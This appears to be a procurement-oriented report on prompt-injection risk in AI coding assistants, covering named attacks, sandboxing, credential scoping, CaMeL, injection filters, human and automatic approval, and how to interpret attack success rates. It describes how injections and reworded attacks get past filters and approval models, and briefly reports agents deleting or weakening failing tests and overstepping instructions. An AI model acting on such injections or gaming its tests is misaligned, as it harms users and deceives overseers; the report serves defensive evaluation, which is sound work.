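Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether different groups of staff can have different policies. According to the page on centrally delivered settings, this is not yet possible, but Anthropic writes elsewhere that customers on its Enterprise plan can do it. A public body that wants stricter rules for teams handling personal data will need to find out which is correct.

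These options may not get much use. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that his company has rarely seen secure managed settings in place. He sells security services and gives no figures, but the number of exceptions makes the claim believable.

A public body can check this assumption itself, which gives better evidence than the vendor's assurance. In Claude Code 2.1.248 and later, a diagnostic command reports whether the central settings loaded, failed to load or were skipped. The body could run it on one machine of each kind, including a contractor's, and ask the vendor to explain any result other than "loaded".

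### Updates arrive

Amazon fixed the GhostApproval flaw in a component that updates itself "unless the customer's network configuration prevents it". ITPro quotes the company as saying that most customers therefore did not need to do anything. Restricted government networks often block such updates, so their users may have needed to act.

The dates in Wiz's report show how such a customer could fall behind. AWS released the fix on 27 May and assigned a CVE number on 23 June, and Wiz published the details on 8 July. A body that blocked automatic updates and relied on the vulnerability catalogue for notice had at most 15 days to update before the attack was described publicly. The flaw was in a background component rather than the plugin that users install in their editor, so a body that records only plugin versions might not realise that the component was out of date.

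There is a case for blocking automatic updates, however. The sabotaged version of Amazon's extension in July 2025 reached users through an automatic release. A body that delays updates for a few days will avoid some bad releases, but it will also run with known flaws for longer. It could take its time testing ordinary updates and install security fixes faster, provided that the vendor tells customers which updates are security fixes.

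Sometimes there is no update to install. Wiz reported the Windsurf flaw to the product's maker, Cognition, on 2 March. Cognition acknowledged the report 16 weeks later and had not released a fix when Wiz published its findings. Before signing a contract, a public body should find out how quickly the vendor has fixed past flaws, how it notifies customers who block automatic updates, and whether it can supply updates that install offline.

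### The developer's full authority is an acceptable ceiling

Microsoft promises that Security Copilot can do no more than its user, but the user's permissions may give an attacker access they otherwise lack, as in the Azure DevOps case.

Anthropic's cloud service shows that tighter limits on an assistant's access are practical. It runs each session in a separate virtual machine with limited network access. The developer's GitHub credential never enters that machine, which instead holds a short-lived credential for the session. A separate server attaches the real credential to traffic bound for GitHub and refuses requests to delete a branch. None of this separation applies by default when the assistant runs on a laptop.

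The hosted service still inherits some of the developer's authority. GitHub's rules determine which branches a session can change, and GitHub applies them to the access that the developer connected. If the developer is an administrator who can bypass those rules, so can the session. Buyers could also confuse hosted sessions with Anthropic's Remote Control feature, which makes a session available in a web browser but runs the agent on the developer's own machine, without a virtual machine to isolate it.

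The vendor should say whether the assistant can run under a separate account with access to a single repository. It should also say which features this would disable, because staff will press for wider permissions if most features stop working.

### Published test results apply to the buyer's configuration

A test result describes one combination of model, product version, operating system, approval mode and sandbox. Plaskett found that security controls could differ widely between the desktop and command-line versions of the same product, and between operating systems. A good result from a sandboxed agent on a Mac may mean little for a department whose Windows laptops cannot run that sandbox.

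The model may also change without the customer choosing a new one. Cursor's automatic setting picks from a wide range of models, some more susceptible to prompt injection than others. In the AIShellJack tests, attacks on Cursor succeeded more often when Cursor chose the model than when the researchers did.

Default settings also change. In Plaskett's list of May 2026, Claude Code's default mode let the agent read files without asking permission, but nothing else. Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, lets it do far more without asking. A public body using the default settings today therefore has quite different protections from a tester who used them in May.

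A published figure also depends on which attacks were tested. In limited testing, Plaskett found that models often refused an obvious instruction to download and run a program, but would follow a similar one when it looked like part of building the software. A body should ask the vendor for the exact configuration and the kinds of attack behind any published figure, and for a repeat of the test in the configuration it plans to use. If the vendor cannot provide a repeat test, the figure may still help the body compare models, but it is weak evidence of how the body's own installation will behave.

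## Which controls limit the damage when an injection succeeds?

A model that does well in testing may still follow the next injection, so a public body should ask whether each control would still work if an attacker were choosing the assistant's actions. A sandbox would still work, unlike an instruction telling the model to be careful. Public bodies should put the controls that would still work in place first, then add filters and approvals, which can catch some of what gets past them.

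### Sandboxes and disposable machines

The operating system stops a sandboxed process, and any program it starts, from opening files outside the permitted folders. A disposable machine separates the agent further from the developer's files. It is a virtual machine or temporary cloud workspace that holds a copy of the project and little else, and the organisation deletes it when the task ends. The GhostApproval attack could only have added a login key to a machine that would soon be deleted if the agent had been working on one of these.

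Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Developers whose tests won't run inside the sandbox will look for a way to switch it off, so a public body should budget for somebody to maintain the configuration.

The sandbox also doesn't protect what the organisation puts inside it. The agent can read a password file in the project folder. OWASP warns that listing the file in .gitignore, which keeps it out of the shared repository, does not hide it from an AI tool. Code that the agent wrote under an attacker's influence can still do damage outside the sandbox, when a developer runs it on an ordinary laptop or a pipeline releases it.

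### Network destinations and credentials

A firewall or proxy can block the agent from connecting to any destination that isn't on a permitted list. This prevents an agent that has read a secret from sending it directly to an attacker's server. OWASP recommends blocking outbound access completely when the current task doesn't need it.

Software projects fetch packages and documentation from many places, so a strict list of permitted sites will break some builds. An internal store of approved packages shortens the list, but somebody has to keep the store up to date. The list also doesn't distinguish between accounts on a permitted site, so one that included GitHub would not have stopped the "Comment and Control" attacks. A list that covers only web traffic doesn't block commands fetched from the domain name system, which many networks leave open. The agent in 0DIN's demonstration fetched its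 command this way.

Credentials need their own limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A narrow credential settles some of those permissions in advance. For example, it might allow the agent to read one repository for one hour, with the receiving service enforcing both limits. A token restricted to the project under review would have stopped the agent in the Azure DevOps demonstration from opening a pipeline in the second project.

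Short-lived credentials are more useful against criminals who collect credentials and use them later, as happened with the Miasma worm, than against an attacker who is already steering the agent. That attacker can complete a theft in seconds, as happened in Utevsky's pipeline test, so limiting what the credentials can access helps more than shortening their lifetime.

A stronger arrangement keeps the credential off the agent's machine, as Anthropic's hosted sessions do with GitHub credentials. An attacker could still misuse the connection during the session but could not steal the credential. These controls mostly add administrative work. Someone has to decide what access each task needs, and tasks will fail when that person grants too little. Some older systems may offer only broad, permanent keys.

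### Protected branches and locked settings

A branch is a separate line of changes in a repository, and organisations usually release software from one main branch. If that branch is protected, the server hosting the code rejects any change without the required checks and approvals. An agent can then push work to its own branch but cannot put it straight into a release.

The server can require somebody to approve a change but can't ensure that they read it properly. According to OWASP, the most common failure in reviewing agents' work is that reviewers concentrate on the change they asked for and miss edits to other files. Agents also sometimes delete failing tests or weaken them so that they pass. OWASP suggests automatic checks that flag deleted tests, and rules that require particular people to approve changes to pipeline and deployment files.

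Protecting the main branch does not protect a pipeline that runs code from other branches. If the pipeline gives every proposed change access to its credentials, an attacker can steal them before anyone merges the change.

The last control in this group is to keep the settings that restrict the agent where the agent cannot change them. An administrator can own the files, or the sandbox can make them read-only. This would have blocked the attack in which Copilot turned off its own confirmation requests. Developers lose some freedom to adjust their tools, and the organisation has to decide which files count as settings. Any project file that can start a program or instruct an agent should count. Agents sometimes have good reason to edit these files, and a reviewer should then approve the change before any tool loads the new version.

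### Separating the stage that reads from the stage that acts

The attack on Cline worked because the pipeline let an agent read strangers' text where it could reach a publishing token. Suppose a council also wants an agent to sort issues on a public project and splits the job into two stages.

In the first stage, the agent reads the issue on a disposable machine that holds no credentials. Even the key for calling the model stays on a separate server. The agent must return a record like this:

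```json
{"type": "bug", "component": "payments", "urgent": false}
```

An ordinary program checks the record. It accepts four types, six components and true or false for urgency, and it rejects any other value or extra field. In the second stage, a script whose only permission is to label issues applies the labels.

An attacker who completely controls the first stage can choose among 48 valid records (4 × 6 × 2). The worst would mislabel a serious bug and delay its repair. The agent has no publishing token to steal, and none of the 48 records causes the script to publish anything.

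The protection weakens if somebody adds a free-text field, such as a summary, that a model in the second stage reads, because the field could carry hostile instructions. OWASP advises treating one agent's output as untrusted when another agent receives it. The stages also must not share files that the first stage can change. The Codex workflow that Novee attacked had this weakness.

A larger job is harder to divide into stages. If the council wants the agent to fix the bug, the first stage has to return code, and no simple checker can confirm that the code is harmless. Separating the stages still keeps secrets away from the agent that reads the issue, but a person has to review the code before a stage with credentials runs it.

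### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar reasoning into a rule for designers. It names three properties an agent may have:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can access and change sensitive internal systems. It works with little human involvement, so the organisation filters everything it reads by author.

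An agent may also change configuration partway through a task. It could research a problem on the web with A and C, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Hostile text from the web might still steer the agent then, but the agent would have no way to send the files out.

The rule is easy to apply in a procurement meeting, but applied strictly, it would require supervision for most everyday use of coding agents. An agent on a developer's laptop often has all three properties, because it reads other people's code, can reach the developer's credentials and can run commands.

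Meta does not claim that an agent with only two of the properties is always safe, and it lists several risks the rule leaves in place, including agents' own mistakes and users who confirm warnings blindly. It also classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious consequence of injection. That may be true for a travel assistant, but an injection could make a triage assistant with only A and B dismiss a real attack, which could be the most serious consequence for a security team.

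The terms "sensitive system" and "session" also need a strict reading. An agent with A and C but no private data could still plant a flaw in code that thousands of people run, so permission to change that code should count as access to a sensitive system. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, but that session is already compromised if the previous one left hostile instructions in a file that the agent loads at the start.

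### CaMeL's two models

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more thorough form of separation, called CaMeL, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. If a developer asks for a reply to issue 412 that states which version the bug affects, the program might look like this:

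```python
report = read_issue(412)
version = extract(report, "affected version", VersionNumber)
post_comment(412, version)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model at the second line. Instructions hidden in the issue could make that model return the wrong version number, but they could not add a fourth line, because the privileged model had already written the program before anything opened the issue.

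The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks a policy written in ordinary code. The policy might block a call that would send private data to an outsider. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which a program presents to gain access.

Most published figures for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated tasks such as banking and travel booking. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that it originally completed 67% of tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, say two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. One was a payment instruction in a document the user had asked the agent to follow, which CaMeL's designers place outside its scope. The other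 appeared to succeed only because the benchmark counted a word-for-word quote from a hotel review as an attack.

Later runs by other researchers found similar security but much lower usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run on the full benchmark, and Garby and his co-authors ran the banking tasks with two models:

| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack present |
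|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policy checks on | 0 of 588 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) with each model |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policy checks off | 5 of 622 | 32 and 34 of 48 (67% and 71%) |

The runs used different models and sometimes adapted code, so they don't prove the original figure wrong. *SecureClaw* also presents a competing system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks and let four attacks through. Even so, buyers should expect strict policies to block a good deal of legitimate work.

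In the two banking rows, fixing the plan in advance appears to provide much of the protection. Garby and colleagues calculate that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include. The policies matter in the other 47, for example when the task already involves sending money and the attacker only has to change the recipient.

The paper also reports a failure with the policies off, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out an instruction for any of its tools, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. Developers make similar requests whenever they ask an agent to follow a bug report or a README.

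Agents that must react to what they see pose a related difficulty. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The privileged model had to plan for every likely situation in advance, and its programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still display a fake cookie notice that sent the agent down the wrong branch of its plan. A coding agent would probably be just as hard to plan for, because it chooses its next step after reading an error message.

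Critics have found several other weaknesses:

- The interpreter can leak secrets. Garby and colleagues give an example in which it fails to tag a variable because the program skips the line that would have changed it, so the variable's unchanged value reveals the secret.
- Policies cover one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues note that CaMeL has no natural way to require that a security agent resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before it runs.
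- Each tool needs its own policy, which Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect to become unmanageable in organisations with hundreds of connected services.
- The protection does not automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that text which one agent treats as data can become part of the next agent's instructions.

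Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the last problem by passing outside data between agents through a separate channel, and no attack in their benchmark then succeeded. They also tested the original design on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Even without policies, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The drop may therefore shrink as models improve.

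These results all come from research code and benchmarks, not from a coding agent working on a real repository. If a supplier says its product uses this design, a public body should ask which tasks the product can complete with the policy checks switched on.

### Injection filters

A filter is meant to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. Filters are easy to add and hardly disrupt work if they rarely flag harmless text, but an attacker can reword an attack until it gets through. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. When they used another model to rewrite the attacks, 28% succeeded, even though the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked.

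Four other defences had also kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but the rewritten attacks got past three of them. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request and so doesn't need to recognise the attack. *SecureClaw* reports a comparison in which 24 of 629 attacks still succeeded against Progent.

Attacks worked far more often when the user had let the outside text determine the agent's action. Filters are still worth having as an extra layer of defence and a source of warnings, but having one does not justify a public body giving an agent wider access.

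### Human approval and the 93% figure

Reports about coding agents often say that users approve 93% of permission requests. The figure comes from Anthropic's account of its automatic approval mode, which doesn't give the number of users, the period covered or the kinds of command involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%, also without those details.

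The 93% and 97% approval rates are a reason to suspect that people click without reading, but they don't measure how often people do so or what share of dangerous commands they approve. Most requests are probably harmless, and if one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The rates also leave out commands that never produced a request. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

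Anthropic's later experiment gives better evidence of how often people refuse dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic approval blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943.

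The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a live system might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automatic mode outperforms people. But even if real engineers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Misleading dialogs make the reviewer's job harder still, because a careful person can only judge what the dialog shows.

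### Automatic approval

In the original design of Claude Code's automatic approval, as Anthropic describes it, a fast check reviews a proposed action, and a slower one reconsiders anything the first would block. The approving model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Hostile text in a bug report therefore cannot reach the approving model directly. A separate filter scans tool results for injections.

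Some actions skip the approving model's check. The agent can edit files inside the project without it, because developers can review those edits later. That is reasonable for most source code, but some project files start programs automatically, so the review may come too late. Installing a package that the project already lists is another standard exception, although installation can run the package's code.

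The approving model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had dangerously exceeded its instructions. With so few cases of the second kind, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up" a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

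Anthropic has since strengthened the mode. After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although Anthropic had seen some of them while making improvements. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded with the mode off, so that test provides little evidence of how much protection the mode adds.

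Automatic review and remembered approvals have both failed in other researchers' tests. Friendly Fire, for example, got past the automatic modes of both Claude Code and Codex. The model that approves actions can make the same kind of error as the agent it supervises, so a public body should use it only alongside a sandbox.

The default also depends on the contract. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. It remained optional for Enterprise customers and organisations using Claude through a cloud provider, though Anthropic planned to make it the default for them too. Administrators can also fix the default centrally.

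Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes important changes to live systems, even though it found that people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous. A public body could reserve human approval for a few actions, such as merging into a protected branch or releasing software, and occasionally insert a harmless test request to see whether the reviewer stops it.

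## How can resistance to prompt injection be measured?

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal under stated conditions. If 3 attempts out of 100 make an assistant reveal a planted password, the rate is 3%. The rate alone is of little use to a buyer, because testers count attempts and successes differently and because the result depends on much more than the model.

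### Counting attempts and successes

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Competitors wrote text for a fixed place in a file, email or web page that an agent would read. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide that action in its final reply to the user.

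The competitors made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, a rate of 3.2%. They submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and the success rate among these was 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues use the rate for all attempts, which is reasonable, but a buyer comparing two tests needs to know whether both calculate the success rate the same way.

The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because that figure counts only the roughly half of those cases in which it also hid the action. A public body will care about the 16%, since a data leak does the same damage whether or not the agent mentions it.

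An assistant with a low attack success rate across all attempts can also be vulnerable in many situations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, at 0.5%, but competitors found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

An attack success rate of zero doesn't show that an agent resists prompt injection if the agent never opened the poisoned file. Zhu and colleagues therefore also report success rates for only those runs in which the agent read it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a safety test of whether models would copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. Several models scored zero because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work.

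### What should accompany the rate

| Information | Why the rate is hard to interpret without it |
|---|---|
| Model and product version | The same model can behave differently in another harness |
| Approval mode | A test in which every command runs leaves out any protection that approval provides |
| Tools enabled | Each tool may bring in hostile text or give the attacker something to use |
| Attacker's goal | Sending a harmless email is a much smaller failure than running a malicious program |
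| Attempts allowed | An attacker with 200 attempts will usually do better than one with a single attempt |
| Whether the attack was adaptive | An attacker who sees the results can improve the next attempt |
| Useful work completed | An agent that refuses every task has a success rate of 0% |

The harness alone can greatly change the result. In *AutoRedClaw*, attacks that tried to plant lasting instructions in AGENTS.md had success rates ranging from 0% to 76.7% across six harnesses running GPT-5.4. A supplier that quotes a result for "GPT-5.4" without naming the harness therefore omits something that could matter more than the model. A result may also apply only to the approval mode tested. Liu and colleagues found success rates of 41% to 84% with AIShellJack in editors that ran every command without asking for approval.

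Testers often don't measure how much legitimate work an assistant completes, although many defences reduce it. In AutoRedClaw, the harness with a 0% attack success rate completed 56.7% of its legitimate tasks while under attack, whereas the one with a 76.7% rate completed 86.7%. A buyer who saw only the attack figures would pick the first harness without knowing that staff might have to redo much of its work.

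Refusing to answer can help an attacker. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 injection attempts that people had planted on GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 complied with none of them, but it returned no answer in 22 runs. If a public body uses an agent to sort security reports, that might be enough for someone who wants a report to go unread. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also complied with none, and in 24 runs it pointed out the injection, often while completing the task. Counting only successful attacks would give the two models the same score.

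A supplier should therefore report how much work the agent completes with neither defence nor attack, with the defence alone, and with both. Comparing the first two results shows how much the defence reduces the agent's output in normal use, and the third shows whether an attacker can stop the agent from working.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

A rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to each attempt. Suppose every hostile text that the assistant reads succeeds with the same probability *p*, and one result does not affect another. The probability that all of *k* texts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

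1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 200, this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. *k* counts only the hostile texts, not everything the assistant reads. Most bug reports are harmless, but one person could file 200 hostile ones, and a build pipeline might process them all without anyone checking them.

A second sum deals with tests in which no attack succeeds. If *n* independent trials produce no success, the true rate could still be above zero. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

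(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to lower that upper bound to 0.1%. The 0% result in AutoRedClaw came from 30 cases, so its upper bound is about 10%. Four of the five models in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* complied with none of the 43 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 7%.

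The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%.

After 100 trials with no successful injection, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate an attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. After 3,000 such trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which gives the same attacker about an 18% chance. The true rate may be far lower, but a short test can't establish that.

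### The 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes an experiment testing what happens when attackers adapt and when they try repeatedly. The agent tested ran the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. That model is long out of date, so its scores don't show how current products would perform, but the method is still useful.

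The evaluators used AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers later used to test CaMeL. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. CAISI fixed faults in the benchmark and added more serious attacker goals, including running a program from an untrusted address and sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.

The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks fairly well, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed these on a random set of workspace tasks and tested them on held-back tasks, so success required wording that worked beyond the tasks used in development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker needn't know the target's exact setup.

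CAISI also examined separately the five goals it had given the attacker. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent followed some instructions far more often than others. Running a malicious program was among the more successful goals and one of the most damaging, because a program can do almost anything else the attacker wants. Stealing, deleting and ransoming a user's largest files succeeded less often, but is still too serious for a public body to ignore. A single average would give that attack the same weight as a harmless email.

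Finally, the evaluators tried each attack 25 times, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

### Where the sums fail

If each attempt at every goal had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, but the measured rate was 80%. Other published results also fall below the formula's prediction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its July 2026 system card, a developer's document on a model's tests and risks.

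| Model tested | Success in one attempt | Attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (five goals) | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (computer use) | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

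The rows come from different tests, so they don't rank the models, but they do show that some attempts are more likely to succeed than others. If an attack always works in one of a test's two scenarios and never works in the other, the average success rate is 50% whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times. The formula would predict near-certain success after a thousand attempts. Real tests show a milder version of this pattern, with successful attacks concentrated in the scenarios where the model is more vulnerable.

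The formula can also underestimate the risk if *p* is the published average. In these tests, the number of attempts was fixed and the attacker had to work on scenarios that somebody else had chosen. A real attacker can look for the weakest scenario and use only that one. The relevant *p* is then the success rate for the attacker's best option, which may be far above the average.

An adaptive attacker also learns from failure, as Canale's did against one of the triage models, so *p* is not constant. The results for different victims are not independent either, because the same wording will probably work on every copy of a product. If 50 departments use the same assistant, they could all fail on the same day.

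A more basic problem with the zero-failure calculation is that it assumes future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Running more trials doesn't reduce the uncertainty about attacks that nobody has written yet. CAISI could have run the old AgentDojo attacks thousands of times and established their 11% success rate very precisely, but the new attack would still have succeeded 81% of the time.

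Both calculations are still useful. The first shows why public bodies should not treat 1% as negligible, and the second shows that 50 trials are too few to support a supplier's claim of near-perfect protection. Neither gives the probability that a particular body's assistant will be compromised this year.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every product. It is cheap, repeatable and useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old weakness. But developers can train on publicly known attacks, and the list goes out of date. Anthropic says its models have reached the top of most public benchmarks, and it has stopped reporting one that no longer distinguished one release from the next. It also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

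Research on adaptive attacks supports that warning. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported a 0% attack success rate. Maloyan and Namiot draw the same conclusion from their review of published studies, though they repeated none of the experiments. Broadly, defences that had let through only a small share of fixed attacks let through most of the attacks designed to beat them. The PIGuard tests described earlier followed the same pattern, though less dramatically.

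These studies arguably make things too easy for the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. In Gray Swan's competition, attackers could see the whole conversation before their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

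The objection that adaptive tests overstate risk is weaker for coding assistants than for most systems, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it without alerting the victim. On a public project, the instructions and pipeline settings may also be visible to everyone. The objection is stronger for a body with a closed repository and a private configuration.

A model's score on a fixed test also depends on which models the test's attacks had previously beaten. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the competition and reran them on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models at rates of 44% to 81%, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A supplier with a fairly strong model could therefore get an excellent score on a test built from attacks on weak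 models.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time, but not always. A tester who checks a supplier's fix by running the old attack once could easily conclude that the fix works when the attack only failed by chance.

### What developers have published

Anthropic's July 2026 system card compares models from different developers on a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks come from a competition and were selected because they worked on several models. All the models were tested with "thinking" turned on, meaning that they reasoned before acting.

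| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic is comparing its own models with its competitors', so a buyer has reason to be careful. But people outside the company wrote the attacks, and the one known difference in test conditions favours the competitors. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Anthropic says its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because the people writing the attacks had tried them directly on that model.

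The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is probably too large to be due to chance. It may shrink or grow with different attacks, because the test uses a fixed set, even though people originally wrote those attacks adaptively. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, and a public body considering that model should look for results from testing it instead of assuming that they improved.

For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic also measured the effect of "probes", its filters for tool results.

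| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking on | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking off | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking on | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking off | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
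| Sonnet 5, thinking on | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

A buyer could form very different impressions of the same product from the first and second columns. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in almost a third of the scenarios. The probes reduced that to a tenth. The table doesn't show how much coding work each configuration completed, so a buyer can't tell from it how the probes affected that work.

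Shade was less adaptive than it may appear, because it had practised on these 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models before Anthropic ran it on the newer ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, some of Opus 5's advantage could be due to Shade's practice against the older model. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might well have done better. Anthropic used to report results from a live bug bounty, in which people attack the newest model directly, but the one for Opus 5 wasn't ready when it published the card.

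Anthropic's models also rank differently in the two tests. Sonnet 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test but clearly worse in the general benchmark. A public body buying a coding agent should give more weight to the coding result, though the small difference in that test could easily disappear with another set of scenarios.

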